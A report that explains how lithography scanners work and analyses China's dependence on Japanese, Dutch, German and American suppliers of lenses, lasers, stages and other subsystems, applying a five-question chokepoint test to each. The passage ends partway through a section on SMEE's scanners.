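# China's dependence on Japanese, Dutch and other foreign parts for chipmaking equipment

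## How chips are printed and when a foreign part becomes a chokepoint

Chipmaking equipment is the machinery that turns blank discs of silicon into working chips. Five companies sell most of it: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands. China is their biggest market. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a panel of the US Congress, collected sales data from all five and found that Chinese customers paid them $38 billion in 2024, or 39% of their worldwide revenue.

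China also builds such machines, and by the committee's figures its toolmakers' share of their home market grew from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. But a Chinese-made machine can still contain a foreign lens or laser, and the fab (the factory that makes the chips) will need chemicals, spare parts and repair work for it long after delivery. Japanese and Dutch companies supply much of this. No single number can measure China's dependence on them, because losing a lens supplier and losing a repair engineer would affect production at different speeds. The dependence also limits China's supply of AI chips, because SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, has no access to the most advanced lithography machines when it makes chips for Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI processors.

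### One pass through the lithography cycle

A chip consists of patterned layers on a silicon wafer. Making one can take more than a thousand steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to an OECD count cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Many of those steps belong to one cycle that the fab repeats layer after layer.

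The cycle starts with a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, or resist. In the usual method, a machine drops liquid resist onto the middle of the wafer and spins the wafer at high speed to spread the liquid into an even film (Murashige, 2023, *Trends in High-End Photoresists*). This machine is called a coater-developer. The wafer then passes to the lithography machine, called a scanner, which sends light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer. The scanner's optics shrink the image and project it onto the resist.

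In the positive resist that fabs now mostly use, light makes the exposed areas soluble. The wafer then returns to the coater-developer, where a fluid washes those areas away. The remaining resist shields the wafer while an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath. imec, the Belgian chip research centre, describes lithography as transferring a circuit design onto a wafer, and etching makes that transfer permanent. The fab then strips off the resist, deposits new material and repeats the process.

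The scanner handles only one of the six steps listed in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), but it largely determines how fine the pattern can be. It also has to place each layer accurately on the one below. Engineers call this accuracy overlay and measure it in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

### The resolution formula

The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

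smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

In a layer of parallel lines, the pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The half-pitch is half that distance, which is the width of a single line when the lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture, or NA, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The coefficient k1 covers everything else about the process, and ASML gives its physical limit as 0.25.

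Chinese fabs work with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), from lasers that emit at 248 nm (krypton fluoride, KrF) or 193 nm (argon fluoride, ArF). In a dry scanner only air lies between lens and wafer, and the numerical aperture then stays below 1. Even at an aperture of exactly 1, with k1 at 0.28, a 193 nm machine would get no further than 54 nm. The way round this was water. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* dates the company's step to 2003, when it began to project the light through a thin layer of water above the wafer. These immersion scanners reach an aperture of 1.35:

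0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

Little room remains to improve resolution by lowering k1. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, a current immersion model, has a rated resolution of 38 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27. The minimum k1 of 0.25 would give just under 36 nm.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nm. Most materials absorb such light, lenses included, so the optics consist of mirrors in a vacuum chamber, each with more than 100 precisely engineered layers. The standard machines have an aperture of only 0.33, and still print lines three times finer:

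0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China (heise online, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*).

### Multiple patterning

A half-pitch of 40 nm means a pitch of 80 nm. To make tighter lines without an EUV scanner, a fab must build a single layer in several rounds of processing, called multiple patterning. Semiconductor Engineering's 2016 article *7nm lithography choices* sets out the main methods. In the most direct one, litho-etch-litho-etch, the fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the lines in between. Any overlay error in the second round makes one gap too wide and the next too narrow.

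Self-aligned double patterning avoids part of that problem. The fab prints coarse lines once, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the original lines. This leaves two thin walls for each line, at half the original pitch. Doing this twice (self-aligned quadruple patterning) gives a quarter of the original pitch. The extra steps mainly use deposition and etching machines.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, made with SMIC's newest process, and measured its wiring. The lowest wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm. To make them by halving the pitch of a printed pattern, the scanner would have to print a half-pitch of 32.5 nm, which is below its physical limit, so SMIC has to quarter a coarser pattern instead. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, can be made by halving and are almost exactly at the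 limit of an immersion scanner. Wires at 80 nm and above need only a single exposure. Ahmad and Wagner inferred these methods from cross-sections, not from SMIC's records, but their measurements closely match the resolution formula.

With this method, SMIC packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of N6, an older process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that does use EUV. But the method is expensive, because the self-aligned steps produce long unbroken lines and the fab must add exposures to cut them where the circuit needs them to stop. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred counted up to five masks in a SMIC patent application for a layer with a 24 nm pitch, one for the starting lines and as many as four for cuts and blocks. The application shows what SMIC's engineers are considering, which may differ from what the fab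 runs.

ASML forecast in 2016 that a whole chip at the 7 nm generation would take 34 lithography steps with immersion scanners alone, or 9 with EUV alone. ASML sells EUV machines and probably overstated the gap, but an estimate from Intel, one of its customers, pointed the same way. Intel's head of lithography hardware said in the same article that an EUV exposure had to replace at least three immersion masks to pay for itself. The NXT:1980Fi immersion scanner can expose 330 wafers an hour, so if one scanner did all 34 steps, it would finish fewer than ten wafers an hour, even without stoppages.

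Each added exposure also brings more defects, heise online points out, and good alignment can only partly make up for them. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the Kirin teardown, estimates that SMIC's defect density at 7 nm is around double that of TSMC's N5 and N6, according to Tom's Hardware. A fab without EUV therefore uses more scanner hours, resist and masks for every good chip, so it loses more chips to a shortage of any of them than a competitor with EUV would.

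### Four kinds of dependence

The simplest dependence is on finished machines. If deliveries stop, a fab cannot expand, but the machines it already has keep running. Chinese fabs have bought many machines in recent years. The House committee found that a majority of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024 went to China.

Dependence on parts is separate from dependence on whole machines, because Chinese toolmakers need parts to build equipment and fabs need them as spares. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that just as chipmakers need equipment, equipment makers need specialised components, which they often buy from other companies. Even ASML, one of the strongest equipment makers, relies on suppliers. Silicon Canals reports that they make most of the parts in ASML's machines and that ASML counted 5,100 of them in its 2025 annual report. The German company Zeiss is its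 only source of lenses and mirrors. ASML told investors, in a passage the committee quotes, that if Zeiss stopped delivering for long, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business."

Fabs also consume materials, including photoresist, gases, cleaning chemicals, polishing compounds and the wafers themselves. If supply is cut off, a fab starts running down its stocks immediately because it uses these materials every day, and some can't be stored for long.

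The last kind is servicing, meaning the engineers, software and adjustments that keep a delivered machine within its tolerances. A fab can't stockpile engineers' visits the way it can spare parts. Scanners need a lot of servicing. ASML says thousands of actuators shift a scanner's optical elements during use, because the light pulses warm and distort them. Service and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

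Governments also treat the four separately. The United States prohibits Americans from servicing machines in China's restricted advanced fabs without a licence. The House committee complained that no ally had taken comparable measures on all tools and services. H.R. 8170, a US bill, would ban exporting immersion scanners to anywhere in China or servicing them there.

### A five-question test for chokepoints

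Writers on export controls use the word "chokepoint" loosely. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) argues that the concept has no clear definition and that some experts use it interchangeably with "leading position". Under a stricter definition, a chokepoint is an input that few suppliers make, that users cannot soon replace, and that a government can withhold. Five questions help test whether an input meets this definition.

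1. How many suppliers exist, and in which countries? Three companies under one government count as one supplier if that government stops exports.
2. Has a fab already qualified a substitute? Qualification is the testing by which a fab approves a new machine, part or chemical for production. A prototype at a trade fair has not passed it.
3. If no substitute exists, how long would copying take, including qualification and the build-up to sufficient volume?
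4. How long would stocks last, counting spares and the remaining life of parts in use?
5. Who has the legal power to stop supply, and does that power reach the item, the buyer and any service attached to it?

The time needed to copy a part matters relative to how long stocks will last. If copying takes thirty months and stocks last twelve, the fab faces an eighteen-month gap. If stocks outlast the copying, the harm from a cut-off is mostly financial. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) proposes a similar set of measures for governments: availability of substitutes, time to replace, concentration of suppliers, and switching costs. It scores each one separately because supply can be highly concentrated even where good substitutes exist. It does not score stocks separately, an omission that matters for chip materials and spare parts.

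Market share is only part of the answer to the first question. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) gives the example of medical masks. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China and made under a tenth at home. When China curbed exports, American shelves emptied. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. China's high market share caused a few bad months but gave it no lasting leverage.

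Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a country controlling 95% of an input has far more power than one controlling 85%, because at 85% the target can turn to other suppliers. Their main example is finance, and the figures may not carry over to optics. A rival payment system can add users fairly fast, but a lens maker with a tenth of the market may need years to double its output, in which case it is a much weaker alternative than its share suggests. Market shares also reflect what buyers chose when they could choose freely. According to the Stimson paper, SMIC and Huawei showed little interest in Chinese suppliers before the US controls because they could buy better foreign products. Dallas (2024) warns that judging American power by market share could make policymakers overconfident.

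Two hypothetical parts illustrate the test. The first is an optical module for an immersion scanner's laser. Three companies make it, two in Japan and one in Germany, and none has more than 40% of the market. A Chinese institute has a prototype, but no fab has approved it. Copying and qualifying the module would take four years, fabs hold ten months of spares, and both governments already require export licences. The module is a chokepoint if Japan and Germany act together, and the shortage would last more than three years. The second part is a rubber seal for etching chambers. One Japanese company has 90% of Chinese sales, but a large Chinese fab has already qualified two local brands. Their makers could expand production in four months, and warehouses hold six months' supply. The seal is not a chokepoint, because chip production would continue even if Japan banned its export.

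Fishman adds that the country cutting supply must suffer much less than its target, a condition the five questions leave out. The five toolmakers got 39% of their revenue from China in 2024, so meeting this condition is far from guaranteed. The condition concerns whether a government would use its power rather than whether it has any.

The time China would need to copy a foreign part is the hardest thing to estimate, because a cut-off can shorten it. The Stimson paper argues that withholding a technology mainly gives the other side a reason to replace it, and Clayton and his colleagues found in company earnings calls and analyst reports that Chinese firms responded to US chip controls with more domestic research. The House committee replies that China was already spending about as much as its toolmakers could absorb, so further restrictions would change little. The committee may well be right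 about money, but CSET identified another obstacle. A new tool needs years of testing and feedback from a working fab, and Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find fabs willing to provide it. A fab that can no longer buy the foreign product has a strong reason to help. Estimates of copying time made before a cut-off are therefore likely to be somewhat too long.

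## Tracing the parts of a lithography scanner to their makers

ASML designs and assembles its immersion scanners in the Netherlands, but many of their parts come from other countries. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists factories in three Dutch towns, in Berlin, in Wilton and San Diego in the United States, and in South Korea and Taiwan. Cymer, the laser maker ASML owns, is in San Diego. The factory in Wilton, Connecticut, builds modules that hold and move the photomask, and the Berlin factory makes parts that hold the wafer. The lens comes from Zeiss, in southern Germany.

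Both the Dutch and American governments have power over the scanner, because ASML also needs American licences for some of its sales to China. Copying the scanner is also harder than it would be if the machine were wholly Dutch. A Chinese company would have to repeat the work of a German lens maker and an American laser maker as well as ASML's.

ASML relies on a single supplier for each of many parts, but this doesn't show whether China depends on those suppliers too. A part may have one maker because nobody else can produce it, or because ASML found it cheaper to pay for one production line than for two. ASML gives cost as the reason for many EUV parts. Each subsystem has to be checked separately.

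### The projection lens and the illuminator

Light from the laser passes through the illuminator, the mask, the projection lens and a film of water before it reaches the wafer. The illuminator turns the laser beam into an even band of light and sets the angles at which the light strikes the mask. The projection lens, a column of about twenty large lenses, shrinks the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size. Designs with the highest aperture add a few mirrors.

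Lens makers judge a finished lens by its wavefront error. In a perfect lens, all the light from one point on the mask would arrive in step at the matching point on the wafer. The wavefront error is the average distance by which the light falls out of step. A good telescope can be out by a fourteenth of a wavelength, which would be 14 nm at the scanner's wavelength. An immersion lens has to stay at around 1 nm or below.

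A rough calculation shows how smooth the glass must be. Twenty lenses have forty surfaces. If the errors of these surfaces are independent, they add up as the square root of their number, so each surface may contribute

1 nm / √40 ≈ 0.16 nm

A bump on glass with a refractive index of 1.56 causes a wavefront error 0.56 times its height. On lenses 20 to 30 cm across, the bumps can therefore average no more than about 0.28 nm in height, roughly the width of an atom. The maker can correct some errors by shifting lenses after assembly, so a single surface can somewhat exceed this limit.

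A company can only polish away errors it can measure, so it also needs instruments accurate to a fraction of a nanometre. This is much of why the lens is hard to copy. Engineers who took a Zeiss lens apart would learn the shapes and spacings of the glass, but not how Zeiss polished, measured and adjusted it.

Carl Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss company that makes chipmaking optics, supplies ASML under an exclusive arrangement, and its capacity limits how many scanners ASML can build. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* puts Zeiss SMT's revenue at €4.1 billion in 2024, up from €1.2 billion in 2016.

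Like Zeiss, Nikon in Japan can make such a lens, and it does so for its own scanners. *Key Technologies and Applications of Excimer Laser as Light Sources in Lithography* (Jiang, 2022) lists Nikon's NSR-S631E scanner with an aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 38 nm, the same as ASML's NXT:1980Di. The two machines are also close in speed, at 270 and 275 wafers an hour. Canon, the other Japanese scanner maker, builds its own lenses too, but the Canon machine listed is a 248 nm model with an aperture of 0.86.

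Nikon makes its own lens, but it sold only 11 immersion scanners in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, rates Nikon's immersion scanners as good as ASML's but says they still can't get into advanced fabs. If that is right, a Chinese company could match the Zeiss lens and still be a long way from a scanner that fabs want. For a government planning a cut-off, though, Nikon's ability to make the lens matters more than its sales, because Germany could not deny China this optical technology without Japan's help.

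*'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부* (배, 2026), a Korean survey of China's scanner suppliers, names two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one in Changchun and one in Shanghai, as the sources of the optical technology. Guowang Optics, a Beijing company, builds exposure lenses based on the Changchun institute's work.

The best evidence of what Chinese lens makers can do in production is indirect. The most advanced scanner that Shanghai's SMEE ships is the SSA600, a 90 nm dry machine, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's 90 nm model in Jiang's table, the PAS 5500/1150C, has a numerical aperture of 0.75, and a Chinese lens for the SSA600 would need about the same. Reaching 1.35 requires larger lenses with smaller errors that collect light at much steeper angles. The House Select Committee on the CCP says that Chinese toolmakers have looked for novel but less efficient solutions because they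 lack optics like Zeiss's.

Some Chinese firms make optics for deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. 茂莱光学's *2024 年年度报告摘要* (2025), the annual report summary of the Nanjing company Maolai Optics, lists a system that widens and shapes a high-power DUV laser beam, which an illuminator needs to do. Maolai raised 563 million yuan from a bond issue in November 2025, partly to expand its production of 248 and 193 nm optics and lenses. The product listing is weak evidence that an immersion scanner uses Maolai's system, and the company's known lens parts for scanners went into a machine that uses 365 nm light, where tolerances are much looser.

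### Glass and crystals

Ordinary optical glass absorbs 193 nm light, so lens makers use very pure fused silica (synthetic quartz glass), and crystals of calcium fluoride where the light is most intense. The glass has to be almost perfectly clear because the light passes through so much of it. If it lost 0.1% of the light in every centimetre, a one-metre path would absorb nearly 10%, and the absorbed energy would heat the lenses and distort them. Uneven density or internal stress also spoils the image, and years of laser pulses slowly compact the glass.

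Corning in the United States, Heraeus in Germany and Shin-Etsu Quartz in Japan supply fused silica for lenses, and Nikon makes its own. Hellma in Germany and Canon Optron in Japan grow calcium fluoride crystals. Chinese companies, including Hubei Feilihua, also make synthetic quartz glass. The hard part is consistently making large blocks with the same properties throughout. A supplier can prove it can do this only by having its glass accepted for a finished lens, so China's progress in glass depends partly on its progress in lenses.

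Three governments would have to act together to cut off these materials. A lens maker can also store glass for years, unlike photoresist. The glass is therefore a weaker point of leverage than the lens.

### The excimer laser

Jiang, who works for Beijing RSLaser, China's leading maker of lithography lasers, describes how such a laser produces light. Its chamber holds argon, neon and a little fluorine. A pulse of 15,000 to 30,000 volts, lasting tens of nanoseconds, excites the argon, which combines with fluorine to form a molecule that can exist only in an excited state. The molecule gives off its energy as 193 nm light and falls apart. Too few of these molecules form if there is too little fluorine, but too much makes the gas absorb the light it produces.

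The light also has to be almost a single colour. Lens makers have so few materials to choose from at 193 nm that they can't correct for colour as they would in a camera lens, so each wavelength focuses at a slightly different height. The laser therefore sends its beam through prisms onto a grating, which returns only a very narrow band of wavelengths.

Jiang gives the tolerances in picometres (pm, thousandths of a nanometre):

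| Process generation | Width of the band, at half its peak | Stability of the central wavelength |
|---|---|---|
| 90–65 nm, dry | 0.25 pm or less | 0.030 pm or less |
| 45–28 nm, immersion | 0.25 pm or less | 0.030 pm or less |
| 14 nm, immersion | 0.25 pm or less | 0.018 pm or less |
| 7 nm, immersion | 0.25 pm or less | 0.012 pm or less |

The permitted width is the same from 65 nm down to 7 nm, while the central wavelength has to become two and a half times more stable. At 7 nm it may drift by only

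0.012 pm / 193,000 pm ≈ 6 parts in 100 million

The grating sits in gas. If the gas is nitrogen, warming it by one degree changes the wavelength that the grating selects by about one part in a million, so a change of 0.06 degrees would use up the whole allowance. Jiang notes that helium is eight times less sensitive but expensive. The laser therefore measures its light continually and corrects the wavelength by moving its optics, with motors that respond in under a tenth of a millisecond.

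Lasers for immersion scanners have two chambers. The first produces a weak pulse at the right wavelength and the second amplifies it. The two discharges must be timed to within 5 nanoseconds of each other, and often within 2. The right delay changes with the state of the gas, so the controller has to recalculate it before each pulse, which at 6,000 pulses a second means every 167 microseconds.

Each discharge also leaves charged particles and metal dust between the electrodes, and a fan has to blow them away before the next one. Going from 4,000 to 6,000 pulses a second cuts the time for this from 250 to 167 microseconds, so the gas must move one and a half times as fast. Because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, the fan needs about 3.4 times the power, and a laser maker can't reach the higher pulse rate just by changing a setting.

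Two companies dominate the supply of lithography light sources. Jiang puts Cymer's share of the market at more than 80%, and at more than 90% for immersion and more advanced systems. Tom's Hardware gives only a combined figure, with Cymer, Gigaphoton and the American company Coherent together supplying more than 80% of ArF lasers. In *Cymer qualifies new argon fluoride (ArF) light source*, Kim reported a new Cymer immersion model, the XLR 960ix, for delivery from the third quarter of 2020.

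Gigaphoton, which grew out of the laser business of the Japanese machinery company Komatsu, is the other established supplier of lasers for immersion scanners. Gigaphoton's *GT65A*, the specification of one of these lasers, lists a power of at least 60 W at 6,000 pulses a second. An earlier model reached 120 W, according to Gigaphoton's *GT64A*. The GT65A's bandwidth is 0.20 to 0.45 pm, measured as the width that contains 95% of the light's energy. Jiang's limit of 0.25 pm is the width at half the peak, so the GT65A's higher figures do not mean that it can miss that limit.

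Gigaphoton could be an important supplier to China despite its small market share. China reportedly expects to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and is aiming for twenty in 2027. Each needs one laser, and a company with even a tenth of the world market could supply that many. If Gigaphoton were free to sell to China, American control over Cymer would do little to slow Chinese scanner production. CSET recommended that the United States and its allies control exports of light sources for ArF immersion scanners, and the recommendation makes sense only if Japan takes part.

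RSLaser shipped China's first high-power excimer laser for lithography in 2018, under a state research programme. Its 193 nm laser is a prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second and is meant for 90 and 65 nm scanners, according to Tom's Hardware. Gigaphoton launched a 45 W laser with the same pulse rate in spring 2005, Thomasnet reported. It later introduced models that fire 6,000 pulses a second, including one that Gigaphoton's *GT61A* describes as made for immersion scanners with a numerical aperture of 1.3 or more.

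An experienced laser maker can raise the pulse rate quickly. Gigaphoton went from 4,000 to 6,000 pulses a second in about a year, so RSLaser's 21-year lag does not mean it needs 21 years to catch up on speed. Reliability probably takes longer. A laser that fires 6,000 times a second for a third of the year produces about 63 billion pulses. Gigaphoton tested its first 6,000-pulse model for up to 20 billion, less than four months' use at that rate, and has spent much of the time since then making chambers and optics last longer.

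### From a laboratory laser to a production part

News reports about Chinese lithography often treat a laboratory result as if a factory could use it. For example, a laser from the Chinese Academy of Sciences produces 193 nm light with crystals instead of argon and fluorine, and the Taiwanese business reporter 陳 presented it as a way to extend chipmaking to 3 nm.

Some of its figures are excellent. It runs at 6,000 pulses a second, and its band is less than 0.11 pm wide, under half of what Jiang's table allows. But its average power is 70 milliwatts, against at least 60 W for the GT65A:

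60 W / 0.07 W ≈ 860

A wafer that needs five seconds of exposure with the Gigaphoton laser would need more than an hour with the crystal laser. The researchers would have to raise the crystal laser's power several hundredfold without widening the band or damaging the crystals, and then show that the laser keeps working for billions of pulses.

The mention of 3 nm is also misleading because this laser has the same wavelength as the ones fabs already use, so it wouldn't print finer lines in a single exposure. It may be smaller, use less energy and need no rare gases, which could matter a good deal to China if the laser ever reaches production.

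### Stages and position sensors

The wafer lies on a stage, a platform that moves it under the lens. The mask has its own stage. During an exposure the two stages move in opposite directions, and the mask moves four times as fast as the wafer because the lens shrinks its image fourfold. ASML's machines have two wafer stages, so one wafer can be measured while another is under the lens.

The NXT:1980Fi's rate of 330 wafers an hour leaves about 11 seconds for each. A wafer holds roughly 90 exposure fields, each up to 26 by 33 mm, which gives the machine about 0.12 seconds per field, including the time to brake and turn round. It does this with nanometre accuracy. Export rules give an idea of the standard: the Dutch government set its dividing line for immersion scanners at an overlay of 1.50 nm, and the American rules extend to 2.40 nm. The stages can't use all of that, because lens distortion,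 heat and errors in measuring the wafer contribute too. If four independent sources of error share 2.40 nm equally, each gets

2.40 nm / √4 = 1.20 nm

The stage can only be as accurate as the sensors that track it. Older scanners use laser interferometers, which measure distance by counting wavelengths of light. The light crosses open air, and a change of one degree alters the air's refractive index by about one part in a million. Over 30 cm, warming by a hundredth of a degree produces an error of nearly 3 nm. ASML's newer immersion machines instead use sensors that read a fine grid from a short distance, so the light passes through little air. The grid has to be accurate over the stage's whole range of movement.

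ASML, Nikon and Canon design their own stages. Keysight and Zygo in the United States sell interferometers for measuring stage position, and Heidenhain in Germany makes precision encoders. China's leading stage company is U-Precision, founded by a research team from Tsinghua University. 배 credits it with both wafer stages and their motion control, but says its participation in the current immersion scanner project has not been officially confirmed. Maolai's annual report lists laser interferometer systems, but companies also use these to inspect lens surfaces, so the listing doesn't establish that Maolai makes stage sensors.

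The motors and bearings of a stage are probably easier to copy than a lens, since China has a large precision machinery industry. It is harder to keep the error at a nanometre while the stage accelerates hard thousands of times an hour. A stage that meets its specification on a test bench may fail when a lens, a laser and a flow of water are added above it, so U-Precision and the scanner maker each need a good product from the other to prove their own.

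### Water and control software

In an immersion scanner, a ring of nozzles around the last lens supplies ultrapure water and removes it. A bubble in the water would distort the image. If the stage moves too fast, the edge of the water film breaks and leaves droplets, which can mark the resist and ruin chips.

Evaporation is a less obvious problem. It cools the wafer, and silicon shrinks by 2.6 parts per million for each degree. If a 300 mm wafer cools by a hundredth of a degree, it shrinks by almost 8 nm, several times the overlay limit. The scanner can correct for uniform shrinkage, but much less well for cold patches.

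ASML and Nikon developed their own water systems, and Qier, a company with roots at Zhejiang University, is working on one for Chinese scanners. The pumps, valves and nozzles don't need exotic materials, but the design depends closely on the shape of the lens and the speed of the stage, so a toolmaker can't just buy a good unit and attach it. Chinese fabs own many ASML machines, and studying one is the closest thing to a shortcut.

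Control software coordinates the subsystems by timing the laser pulses to the movement of the stages, keeping the wafer in focus, and predicting how the lens will distort as it warms. Much of that depends on numbers that engineers can get only by running machines for a long time. @lithos_graphein considers this ASML's most valuable asset, and says that about 350 advanced scanners in China produce a stream of machine data that even the fabs running them can't see, and that ASML uses such data to improve its designs.

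@lithos_graphein is arguing against H.R. 8170, which would make ASML abandon those machines, and so has a reason to stress what China would gain from them. CSET partly agrees, as it lists reverse engineering among the things that could speed up Chinese toolmakers. But although data from a Zeiss lens and a Cymer laser would show Chinese engineers how those parts behave and what they have to correct, it would not give them the parts. The data would help most with software, water handling and stages, where China mainly lacks experience.

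### What EUV adds

In an EUV scanner, the two hardest subsystems are even harder to make. No gas laser produces 13.5 nm light, so the source fires tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum, tens of thousands a second, and hits each with two laser pulses. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second, much stronger, turns it into a plasma so hot that it emits EUV light, which a large curved mirror collects. The German company Trumpf makes the laser, Zeiss makes the mirror, and most of the rest of the source comes from Cymer's engineers in San Diego. Tin that splashes onto the mirror makes it reflect less light, so the source must protect the mirror while it runs.

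The scanner's mirrors carry alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each pair is about 7 nm thick, half the wavelength, so that the weak reflections from all the layers add up. Even so, a mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After eleven reflections, including the one at the mask,

0.70¹¹ ≈ 2%

remains. If each surface reflected 69%, the wafer would receive about 15% less light, and the scanner would slow down accordingly.

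The mirrors must also be smoother than the lenses of an immersion scanner. If the six projection mirrors together may put the light out of step by at most a fiftieth of a wavelength, or 0.27 nm, each can contribute 0.11 nm. Because reflected light travels the height of a bump twice, the surface error may be only about 0.055 nm, a fifth of what is allowed for an immersion lens surface. Zeiss is the only company that has delivered such optics for production scanners, so there is no Japanese alternative.

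CSET singled out EUV light sources, laser amplifiers and optics as parts that allies should control. The institutes in Changchun and Shanghai both do research on EUV optics. That research matters little for chips made in 2026, because no Chinese fab has an EUV scanner in production, but it will affect how long SMIC has to keep using multiple patterning.

### Applying the chokepoint test

It is unclear how many foreign parts Chinese immersion scanners contain. One Tom's Hardware article says that many critical components still come from Japan and that delays at "local suppliers" have held production in 2026 to about five machines, but it doesn't make clear whether those suppliers were Japanese or Chinese. *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, in The Standard, cites one anonymous source in identifying the manufacturer as Aishengna, a state-owned company. A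 Tom's Hardware article on Aishengna says it isn't known what Japanese equipment the machines contain, if any. Japanese parts are plausible because Japanese companies make both immersion optics and immersion lasers, but these reports don't provide enough information to estimate a percentage.

The effect of an embargo depends on whether the part is for a new Chinese scanner or for an ASML machine already in a fab. A lens normally lasts as long as its scanner, so fabs could keep printing for years after a lens embargo, but a Chinese scanner maker without a lens of its own couldn't finish a single machine. Laser chambers wear out, so a laser embargo would hurt both fabs and scanner makers.

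The copying times below are rough judgements based on the gaps described above. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group cited by Tom's Hardware, expects a commercially viable Chinese immersion scanner for 7 nm chips between 2032 and 2038. Such a machine needs every subsystem, so at least one may well take that long, but others could be ready much sooner. The stocks column covers how long a part lasts or how well it stores, because Chinese companies don't publish their inventories.

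| Subsystem | Foreign makers | Chinese substitute | Time to copy | Wear and storage | Who can withhold it | Chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lens and illuminator | Zeiss (Germany), Nikon (Japan) | Guowang and two institutes; shipping scanners are 90 nm dry models | Probably 5–10 years | Lasts for the scanner's life | Germany, the Netherlands and Japan together | Yes, for new Chinese scanners |
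| Lens glass and crystals | Corning (US), Heraeus and Hellma (Germany), Shin-Etsu Quartz, Nikon and Canon Optron (Japan) | Feilihua and others; use in an immersion lens unproven | Several years | Stores well | US, Germany and Japan together | Weak |
| Immersion laser | Cymer (US), Gigaphoton (Japan) | RSLaser; 4,000-pulse prototype for 90 and 65 nm | Perhaps 3–6 years, mostly for reliability | Chambers and optics wear out | US and Japan together | Yes, for new scanners and existing ones |
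| Wafer and mask stages | ASML (Netherlands, US, Germany), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | U-Precision; role in current scanner unconfirmed | Perhaps 2–5 years | Long-lived, with some wearing parts | Netherlands, US and Japan | Likely, but easing |
| Position sensors | Keysight and Zygo (US), Heidenhain (Germany) | Possibly Maolai | Perhaps 2–5 years | Long-lived and easy to store | US and Germany | Uncertain |
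| Water-handling unit | ASML, Nikon | Qier | Perhaps 2–4 years | Some parts wear out | Netherlands and Japan | Weak |
| Control software | ASML, Nikon | The scanner makers' own | Depends on hours of running in a fab | Existing copies keep running but need adjustment | Netherlands, US and Japan | Likely, through lack of data |
| EUV light source | Cymer (US), Trumpf (Germany) | Research only | Probably 10 years or more | No Chinese production fleet to supply | US or Germany alone | Yes |
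| EUV mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) | Research only | Probably 10 years or more | No Chinese production fleet to supply | Germany alone | Yes |

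## Judging China's own lithography scanners

All these subsystems also have to work together in one machine, at full speed, for years. Chinese companies have built or announced several scanners since 2011, and some are much closer to production than others. Any new scanner has to get through the same five stages:

1. **Light.** The source produces the right wavelength and the optics carry it through the machine.
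2. **Test pattern.** The machine prints lines in resist, perhaps very slowly and on only a few wafers.
3. **Delivery.** A fab receives the machine and starts testing it.
4. **Qualification.** The fab has run enough of its own wafers to approve the machine for production.
5. **Volume production.** The machine prints chips for sale, month after month, with good overlay, throughput and uptime (the share of the time it is fit to work).

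The delivery of a scanner to a fab does not show that it is ready for production. Toolmakers often deliver unfinished machines because they need a fab's wafers to find the faults, so a scanner can spend years in a leading fab without printing any chips for sale.

ASML took many years to get from an EUV prototype to commercial use. It had a working prototype in 2001 and installed machines at research partners such as imec from 2006, but Samsung and TSMC introduced the first commercial EUV processes only in 2018 and 2019, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Immersion lithography took less time but was also difficult. Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, writes that the first wafers exposed on ASML's immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects. Bubbles in the water were one cause, and ASML's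 remedies included a curtain of carbon dioxide gas to steady the water.

Raaijmakers also points out that Chinese sources report precision but never seem to report throughput. A toolmaker can make a scanner look precise by running it slowly, because positioning errors, bubbles and stray droplets get worse with speed. Raaijmakers thinks a commercial immersion scanner needs to expose around 100 wafers an hour, about a third of the rate of ASML's best machines.

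### SMEE's dry scanners and its missing immersion tool

Among Chinese companies, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build lithography scanners the longest. It started in 2002 with a state contract to develop a dry 193 nm scanner and fell well short of that goal, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMEE earned about $50 million from a 248 nm model in the early 2010s but dropped it for lack of interest.

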